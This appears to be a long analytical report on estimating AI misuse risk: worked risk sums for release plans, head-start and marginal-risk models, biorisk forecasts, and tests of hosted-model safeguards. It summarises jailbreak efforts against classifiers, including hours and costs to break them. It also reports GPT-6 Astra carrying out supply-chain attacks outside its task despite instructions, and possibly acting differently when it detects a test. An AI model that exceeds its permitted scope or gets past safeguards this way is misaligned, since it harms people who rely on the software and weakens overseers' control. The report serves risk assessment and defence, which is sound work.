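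A safety case is harder to make for a model in training than for a finished product such as an aircraft, because the model may become more capable during the run that the case is supposed to justify. Tests of an earlier version therefore provide only limited evidence about a later one. A sound safety case would have to state how much improvement it allows for and what result would invalidate it and require the developer to stop and reassess. OpenAI recognises part of this difficulty when it notes that new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

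Someone also has to decide whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually decide which companies must submit safety arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until then, a company that writes a safety case for a training run will usually also decide whether to accept it.

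## Calculations and expert forecasts of risk under different release choices

The companies' frameworks don't give probabilities, so they can't show how much safer one release plan is than another. Calculating the difference requires inputs, many of which are guesses, but the calculation still shows which guesses affect the result most and how wrong they would have to be to reverse a decision.

### A worked risk sum

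All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that people try 100 times a year to cause serious harm with a model's help, and that each attempt with full access (no refusals and no filters) has a 1% chance of success. If the developer publishes the weights, every attempt has full access, and the expected number of harms is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0 a year. The chance of at least one harm in a given year is about 63%, because some years would bring two or more harms and others none.

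Suppose the developer hosts the model and its safeguards fail to stop 2% of the attempts. The expected number of harms is then 100 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that someone steals and spreads the weights, giving all 100 attempts full access. Theft adds 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05 expected harms, for a total of about 0.07 a year.

In this example, the developer should probably spend its next pound on security against theft. Halving the chance of theft would prevent 0.025 expected harms a year, while halving the safeguards' failure rate would prevent 0.01. Even perfect safeguards would leave the 0.05 expected harms a year from theft. Cutting either rate by one percentage point prevents about the same amount of harm, so the developer should choose whichever cut costs less, but the chance of theft can fall further because it starts higher.

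That advice depends on what the thief does. If the thief keeps the weights secret and makes only five attempts a year, theft adds 0.05 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, one-eighth of the 0.02 a year from failed safeguards. But a stolen copy keeps working, and the chance that a theft has happened reaches about 14% by the end of the third year. The risk from theft therefore grows for as long as the model remains useful to attackers, while the risk from failed safeguards stays the same.

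The sum also shows that postponing a launch may achieve little. Delaying the hosted release of a finished model removes the 0.02 but leaves the 0.05, because thieves can steal an unreleased model. The sum leaves out the model's own unauthorized actions, which a delay also does little to prevent.

Next, suppose 60 of the 100 attempts could use an equally good model from elsewhere. Those attempts will cause 0.6 expected harms a year whatever this developer does, so only the other 40 count towards its marginal risk.

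| Route to harm | Expected harms a year | Marginal risk if 60% of attempts have a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, safeguards fail | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Hosted model, weights stolen | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Published weights | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The substitutes reduce the expected harm from every route by the same proportion, so theft is still worse than failed safeguards and publication is still much worse than either. They also reduce the apparent value of caution. Hosting the model instead of publishing it prevents 0.93 expected harms a year without substitutes and about 0.37 with them.

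### How much a head start is worth

The timing of a release matters most when people can use a delay to repair something. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model can find 1,000 unpatched flaws in widely used software. The developer gives it to defenders first, and they halve the number of unpatched flaws every two months, leaving 500 after two months, 250 after four and 125 after six. Defenders fix three quarters of the flaws in the first four months, but only 125 more in the next two. The burden that waiting places on honest users doesn't shrink in the same way, so at some point a longer delay stops being worthwhile.

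Halving every two months is a plausible pace. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses industry data in which the software sector takes about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. If defenders fix the same share of the remaining flaws each day, the number would halve about every 44 days, leaving about 150 after four months. Progress may be slower in practice, since defenders must find a flaw before they can start fixing it.

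A delay doesn't protect against attackers who already have an equivalent model, because they can exploit the flaws while everyone else waits. It also helps very little if the developer withholds the model from defenders too, since most of the 1,000 flaws will remain when the model is released. Some equipment is never patched, so a hospital that can't update its scanners is as exposed in the fourth month as in the first. The risk from biological weapons can't be reduced by patching a list of flaws, so a delay helps there only if someone uses the time for another defence, such as stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

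Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that a head start works, meaning that the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, then

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

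The fraction is the chance that defenders win the race if there is no time limit, and the bracket is the chance that either side finishes before the release date. Commey's baseline rates are 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, which give a four-month head start about a 50% chance of success. In a less favourable example, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start then has an 11% chance of success, and a longer one would barely help because the maximum is one in nine.

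### When withholding delays the defenders

Commey uses these rates in a broader comparison of four policies for a model that can help with both attack and defence. The developer can host the model with controlled access, give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later, publish the weights immediately with default safeguards, or publish them immediately with almost no restrictions. The outcome depends on skilled attackers such as state agencies, opportunists who use whatever is easy to get, and many scattered defenders.

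Withholding a model only delays skilled attackers' access to the capability, because they may steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign release. Commey assumes that the wait for an adequate substitute is random, with a constant chance of ending at any moment. At the baseline rates, skilled attackers wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years.

If the capability is withheld for a year, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute by then, and defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate publication would have given both groups the capability, raising the attackers' chance by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. More generally, publication adds q × e^(−λt) to what a group can do by time t, where q is how useful the capability is to the group and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. If the capability is equally useful to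 both groups, publication adds more for the group that is slower to find substitutes.

The case for publication is weaker when the attackers are opportunists, because they have few other routes to the capability and publication gives them almost all of it at once. Publication can also favour attackers who find substitutes faster than defenders do, if the capability is much more useful to them. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to them, so publication adds slightly more to attack than to defence.

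Publication may do better than controlled access if attackers would find a substitute quickly enough. The break-even speed depends on θ, the disadvantage of publishing if attackers could never find a substitute, measured as a fraction of all the damage skilled attackers would do with permanent access. In a simplified version of the calculation, the break-even rate is ρθ/(1 − θ), where ρ is the discount rate, set at 0.35 a year. If θ is 0.5, publication is better when attackers need less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, the threshold falls to about nine months. If θ is 1 or more, publication is worse at any speed, because opportunistic misuse and permanent losses outweigh everything that defenders gain.

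In the full calculation, Commey's baseline favours a defenders-first period of 1.72 years followed by publication. Immediate publication with default safeguards is a close second. The exact length means little because it is near the two-year maximum Commey allowed. A run over 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs is more informative. Publication with safeguards was the best option in 43.6% of them, a defenders-first period in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

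These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the combinations when all the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide. It wins 2.5% when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter.

The score also includes benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, so the "best" option is not necessarily the safest. As the assumed benefits of openness rise from the bottom quarter of their range to the top quarter, the share for controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. The 43.6% therefore partly reflects how valuable open models are assumed to be, not only how safe publication is.

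Commey models catastrophes in little detail. The permanent losses from publication are a single expected cost, which the analyst enters. An assessor who thought published weights might help to start an epidemic would enter a far larger cost and could easily find that a different release option scores best. The model also assumes constant, independent rates, so it can't represent a leak that gives everyone access on the same day.

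Commey calls the inputs illustrative. Nobody has measured how long skilled attackers need to get a substitute by any route, or how many attackers would depend on a public release. The closest evidence Commey cites is an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that open-weight models trail comparable closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. However, this gap between release dates is not the time a particular attacker needs to get a substitute. The calculation is most useful as a list of what an assessor should find out before claiming that a delay protects anyone.

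### A game between developer, defender and attacker

Landolt and colleagues ask how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The developer moves first, choosing immediate public release, a period of defender-only access, or an embargo that keeps the model from both the defender and the attacker. The defender and attacker then race in weekly rounds to patch or exploit the same flaws.

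The attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the player's AI model. The attacker can also work backwards from a shipped patch to the flaw it repairs, so shipping a patch puts users who haven't installed it yet at some risk.

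The main result follows fairly directly from the lengths of these two sequences. The table gives average times for one flaw, found by adding the expected waits at each step. It uses the game's assigned success rates for two Anthropic models, the older Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview. It leaves out the attacker's route through shipped patches.

| Who has the newer model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
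|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 82 days | 92 days |
| Both sides | 50 days | 71 days |
| Defender only | 82 days | 71 days |

Giving both sides the newer model speeds up the attacker by 32 days and the defender by 21. The defender ships before the attacker is ready only if the defender alone has the newer model. In the game, attacks become more frequent as the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the defender is hardly better off.

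With two flaws, the best release choice for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks of defender-only access, which lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to that model. Landolt and colleagues also varied the success rates at random, 150 times for each of four transitions between successive models, and some period of defender-only access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws.

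Those percentages are less reassuring than they look because the success rates come from a language model. The "experts" were five personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all running on GPT-5.1. They converted benchmark results into weekly chances of success, and their disagreements determined how much the inputs varied in the random draws. The true uncertainty could be much wider, because five prompts to one model may share mistakes that five human specialists with different experience would not.

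The best length for the head start is also sensitive to the game's assumptions. With one flaw instead of two, it falls from 24 weeks to 12. Real software has many flaws, but the game allows at most three because the calculation grows so quickly as flaws are added. No public data show what delay costs a developer, so Landolt and colleagues chose a value that makes a limited head start the best choice. Some head start remained best for Mythos Preview across the range of costs they examined, but its length changed with the cost.

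Most importantly, the attacker in this game cannot get the newer model, or anything as good, until the developer releases it, because the game leaves out theft, leaks from partners and rival releases. If attackers found substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, they would have about a 35% chance of finding one within the 24 weeks. The game therefore gives good reason to think that a head start can help, but it is a poor basis for choosing how many weeks the head start should last.

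Landolt and colleagues cite two related studies from 2025 that use human experts. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate risk from benchmark scores. Barrett and colleagues divide cyberattacks into steps and ask both human and simulated panels how much AI helps with each step. As Landolt and colleagues describe them, both studies are meant to inform decisions about whether to deploy a model, and neither addresses when to release it.

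### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Substitutes matter to both calculations, though Commey's includes them and the game leaves them out. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for judging open models against their substitutes. They accept that developers cannot recall published weights and can hardly monitor their use, but argue that these facts alone do not show that publication adds much danger. An open model may give accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but if the same information is on the internet, publishing the model may change little.

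Kapoor and colleagues propose that an assessor should first name the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the risk and defences that already exist without open models, and only then look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The assessor should also ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this scheme, they found six incomplete. They considered those six insufficient on their own to show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong.

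Using the same scheme, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models could learn to depict a particular person, needed little skill or computing power, and had already caused documented harm.

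The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now needs re-examining. Landolt and colleagues report that the UK institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. Mythos Preview is a hosted model, but an open model with similar abilities would need a new assessment under the same scheme.

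The main objection is that small increases add up when many developers apply this reasoning in turn. Suppose each developer may publish a model that adds at most 0.1 expected harms a year to the existing level, which starts at 0.6. If ten developers each publish a model that adds exactly 0.1, every assessment is accurate and every release complies with the rule, but the total rises to 1.6 and nobody has assessed the full increase. If the rule measured every release against the original 0.6, the second release would break the limit.

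*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls the problem "risk creep". OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss illustrates how it might begin. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each new model could then become part of the next developer's baseline.

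The substitute may also match the new model less closely than the assessor thinks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that developers find it hard to measure even their own models' abilities, let alone a rival's. If a developer overrates the rival's model, it will underrate the marginal risk of its own. Two models with slightly different strengths can also do more harm together than either could alone. In the worked example, the new model would then help some of the 60 attackers who were assumed not to need it.

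A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects on moral grounds to judging AI models by their marginal risk. The author writes that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but that few people would accept it from someone who puts everybody's life at risk. The author also thinks the practice discourages cooperation, since developers should be agreeing not to build models with unacceptable risks.

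The team behind the 2024 paper defended marginal risk in a reply to a reader on AI Snake Oil, a newsletter, explaining that "marginal" didn't mean small and agreeing that people should assess the risk proactively. The paper also permits other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so an assessor can compare a new model with the world of 2023. It says that the scheme is an incomplete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

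There is also a practical reason to estimate the difference in risk. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that absolute risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. In the example with ten developers, the total would still reach 1.5 if the tenth refused to publish.

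The replies successfully defend marginal risk as a measurement, but not as a rule for permitting releases, because the tenth developer's refusal looks futile only after nine others have released models under the same rule. An assessor can deal with much of the problem by reporting how a release changes risk compared with both today's world and the world at a fixed earlier date, alongside an estimate of the total risk. Someone must then be responsible for that total, and a single company is badly placed to take on that responsibility.

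### Forecasts of an epidemic with and without safeguards

For biological weapons, experts have estimated the total directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* presents forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute invited the generalists because of their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

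The institute asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. For some scenarios, it also asked about the effect of protective measures.

| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
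| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with protective measures | 0.4% |

Under the protective measures, governments would require the most capable models to be proprietary, with closed weights, and developers would protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. In the median forecasts, these measures together removed about 90% of the increase in risk under the influenza scenario. The remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points amounts to at least 100 expected deaths a year, because the epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people.

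This is some of the most direct evidence that informed people expect release conditions to matter, but it does not isolate the effect of the release method, because the 0.4% figure applies to all the measures combined. Perhaps closed weights account for most of the reduction, or perhaps screening would stop most attackers even if they had an unrestricted model. A developer cannot claim the full reduction for a hosted model unless the screening is also in place. It can claim even less for a model with published weights, which by definition are not closed, and which lose most of the protection that refusals provide because users can train the model not to refuse.

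The panel badly misjudged when AI would reach the capabilities in the scenarios. Most of the experts expected this to happen between 2030 and 2040. But tests in April 2025 by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, showed that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test.

The yearly risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts were imagining a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected, and they may have assumed that other dangerous abilities would arrive at the same time. They may also have misjudged how much a good score on this test would help a real attacker. Since they were wrong about the date, they might revise the 1.5% up or down.

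The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* later compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial. The research group Active Site ran the trial in mid-2025 to test how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. The generalists predicted the results more accurately than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said they would associate a fivefold improvement in skill in a future trial with a doubling of that risk.

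The trial tested how well the panel could predict a laboratory result. Nobody can check a forecast of a 0.3% or 1.5% chance of an epidemic in a single year this way, because the likely outcome under either figure is no epidemic. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's answers, which may reflect both better evidence and people copying each other.

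### What such numbers can support

Comparisons between release plans are usually more reliable than estimates of the total risk. In the worked example, publication is about 14 times as risky as hosting whether there are 10 attempts a year or 10,000, because the number of attempts and their chance of success affect both plans equally. If each of these two inputs could be three times too high or too low, the expected harm from publication could be between 0.11 and 9 a year, but the ratio would stay the same. The ratio would change if publication attracted more attackers, or if the estimates for theft and safeguard failure were wrong.

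In the biological forecasts, too, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is probably more reliable than either figure alone, because the same people made both estimates and a general tendency to overestimate the risk of epidemics would raise both. Neither figure is precise enough to show that a particular model falls below a legal or ethical limit.

All of these calculations also concern people who misuse a model. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, and Commey and Landolt and colleagues assume the developer already has a finished model. None of the results can show that a model is safe to train or use inside the company.

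An assessor can also start from an acceptable level of risk and calculate how reliable the safeguards need to be. Suppose the developer will accept 0.1 expected harms a year, and theft accounts for 0.05. That leaves 0.05 for misuse that gets past the safeguards. If attempted misuse would cause one expected harm a year without safeguards, the safeguards may fail in at most 5% of attempts. If 59 independent test attacks all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the safeguards' failure rate is below 5%, provided the test attacks are as good as those real attackers would use.

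## Tests of safeguards on hosted models

Testers rarely measure a single failure rate for a model's safeguards, although one would make risk easier to calculate. They usually report how many hours or dollars they needed to get past the safeguards, or what the model did with the safeguards switched off. An assessor has to know which kind of result they have before using it to estimate risk.

### The layers and what they cost

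A dangerous request to a hosted model has to get past several safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for an imaginary developer. An identity check makes it hard for a user to open a second account. An input classifier checks each request and blocks those that look harmful. The developer has also trained the model to refuse such requests, and an output classifier checks the answer together with the request and can block the answer. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and staff can report the worst cases to the authorities. The developer also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours to resist known jailbreaks.

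These layers support one another. If a classifier catches one harmful request in five, someone who needs fifty answers would trigger it about ten times and would probably lose the account. The ban would have little effect without an identity check to stop them from quickly opening another account. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful requests in a field, because an attacker who has one can get all fifty answers while rarely triggering a safeguard.

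Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, while identity checks and bans mainly take up staff time and frustrate some customers. Classifiers are more expensive because a second model has to process the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that needed 23.7% more computing than the unguarded model and refused an extra 0.38% of real requests.

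A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computing needed for the checks. Their system starts with a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the model already produces while it writes an answer. The probe adds almost no computing and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The full system uses 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. If that generation still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%, though this conversion is rough because the two papers measured different versions.

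In a month of background tests on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than their own measurements suggest. The previous-generation system in their comparison flagged 0.073%, and two intermediate designs flagged less than 0.04%.

The average also doesn't show who gets refused. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a virologist could be refused regularly while most customers never are. Trusted access can spare the virologist these refusals, but the developer then relies more on its account checks, because a dishonest user who passes them gets a less guarded model.

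### Tests with the safeguards off and on

A model may score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* therefore advises developers to check which is the case. A safeguards-off test rules out refusal because the assessor uses a version of the model that answers everything.

If a model is too weak to help with misuse even without safeguards, its developer can argue that it needs no special ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. Otherwise, the developer has to argue that its mitigations will prevent misuse, which requires testing the model with its safeguards on.

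Testing a model with its safeguards off shows the most that attackers could do with it only if they are no better equipped than the testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself.

A safeguards-on test measures how much effort it takes to get the model's help. The residual risk also depends on how many people would make that effort, which neither this test nor a safeguards-off test measures. For example, suppose 100 people attempt an attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. Hypothetical model A would raise this chance to 5% but takes 200 hours to jailbreak, while hypothetical model B would raise it only to 0.2% but takes ten minutes. A looks safer than B in a safeguards-on test but more dangerous in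 a safeguards-off test. If all 100 people would spend ten minutes on a jailbreak but only two would spend 200 hours, the models add about the same risk: A adds 2 × 4.9% = 0.098 expected successes and B adds 100 × 0.1% = 0.1. If five people would spend 200 hours, A adds more than twice as many expected successes as B.

### What Astra did with its classifiers off

AISI's most demanding cyber test so far, called Zero Energy, shows how much a result with safeguards off depends on the test's setting. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed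 in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 78% in this setting. But no security staff were watching the network, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a set-up error gave the models more access than AISI intended. The public versions also have safeguards and monitoring. However, a skilled person directing the model, or a larger budget, might produce better results than AISI got. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

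In another test, published on its website on 28 September 2026, AISI examined whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out attacks that nobody had asked for. The model worked on a security task inside a simulation and could reach software outside the task's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers meant to block such activity.

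This is good evidence that Astra was more willing than its predecessors to exceed its instructions in this situation. The 29.2% figure does not measure how often the public version attacks somebody, which also depends on how often ordinary work puts the model in a comparable situation and how often the safeguards fail to stop an attack. As a hypothetical example, if one task in 10,000 were comparable and the safeguards missed 5% of attacks, the public rate would be 0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.05, or about 1.5 attacks per million tasks. If the safeguards missed half of the attacks, the rate would be about 15 per million.

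The 29.2% figure may not hold in real use. Astra may have detected that the environment was simulated and behaved differently. It also often requested permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

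In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work, according to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra was also flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. These results and the earlier ones could both be right, because a model may behave better across ordinary tasks but worse in the rare situation where an attack would help it reach its goal. That rare situation probably matters more for catastrophic risk, so the better average is only modestly reassuring.

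### Novices with a model to help them

To measure how much a model helps a person, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. Testing the model alone with its safeguards off does not show this. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This figure compares odds, not success rates, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the other group would have, rather than 47%.

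Writing feasible instructions is also easier than carrying them out. Hong and colleagues reported in 2026 on Active Site's trial, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory.

Forecasters lowered their risk estimates after seeing the trial's results, and whether they were right depends partly on which safeguards the participants faced. If the models answered everything, a small benefit suggests that models of that generation were not much help to novices, and the result bears on inherent risk. If the models had their normal refusals and classifiers, the same small benefit could mean that these safeguards blocked help the models could have given. The trial would then be better evidence about honest novices using a guarded product than about attackers, because participants in a laboratory study have little reason to spend weeks on jailbreaks. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence of low risk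 should therefore state the safeguard settings for each model. Even if all safeguards were off, the result would apply to models from mid-2025 and not to Astra.

### Anthropic's classifier studies

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None produced a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no one got more than six.

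This prototype refused far too many legitimate requests for use in a product. The 23.7% and 0.38% figures are for later classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks instead of human testers. With these classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% without them. No system in the study had both the thousands of hours of human testing and the low figures.

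Cunningham and colleagues had people attack every version of the safeguards they compared, including the one that takes little compute to run. They counted a flaw as "high-risk" when one attack method got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

| Anthropic system | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the main tests | Computing cost compared with previous generation |
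|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| Classifier that reads answers alongside requests | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues report one flaw in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, the lowest rate of any system they tested. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and the person who found the flaw needed 30 hours. But the low rate could be due to luck. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 flaws on average, and if the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions, the rewards and the guarded models also changed between rounds. The evidence that the final system is much cheaper to run is therefore stronger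 than the evidence that it is harder to beat.

The zeros in the table can also be misleading. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's results alone would therefore have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

Getting past a classifier can also make a model less useful. Two methods that worked against the previous generation of classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. A model that gives confident wrong answers is likely to mislead a novice. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage, and the gap between the two methods' scores suggests this is realistic.

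### Expert hours, and what they buy

By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For two leading systems released six months apart, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier one's protection against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the later one's.

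That is real progress, but the evidence comes from two systems in one of the best-defended fields. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that their team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. Safeguards improved where companies had worked on them, so an assessor cannot assume that a newer model is better protected.

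The seven hours AISI's experts spent on a jailbreak is best read as the time needed for the first successful attack. AISI expects a novice planning a massacre to need far longer, and it cautions that a model's compliance is not the same as risk, since the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. But if an expert posts a jailbreak online, the next person may need only minutes to reuse it. How long later attacks take depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds.

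The version that experts test may also differ from the one customers get. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so AISI had no comparable figure for the product.

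*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

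The Fable 5 result shows why a rating has to name the safeguards along with the model. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 and, with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. If a test in the system card (the developer's report of its tests on a new model) was run with safeguards off, its result applies equally to both. The two have the same inherent risk, and a thief who stole the weights of either would get the same model. The $14,000 figure, however, applies only to Fable 5.

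If Mythos 5 answers requests that Fable 5 would block, Anthropic has to compensate by controlling who can use Mythos 5 and monitoring what they do. The argument that Anthropic's misuse standard requires can rest largely on classifier tests for Fable 5, but for Mythos 5 it has to rest on evidence that dishonest users cannot get through the account checks. More testing of Fable 5's classifiers cannot provide that evidence.

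### From hours to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues work out how a developer could combine the two kinds of test. They consider attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a project would involve. Paid testers try to get each one answered, in any order they like, and graders score the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). This gives a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got answered after a given time. Banning testers would waste their time, so the developer instead adds the hours they would have lost to a ban. Another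 team estimates this delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

Experts then estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), and how long attackers persist before giving up. They also estimate p(t), the chance of success after t days of work, both without the assistant and with an unguarded version of it. Safeguards-off tests provide evidence for the unguarded version. The expected harm per year is

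R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where f(t) describes how persistence varies among attackers. The integral is the average chance of success over all of them.

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded model. With safeguards, the attacker also spends E(r) days evading them, so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

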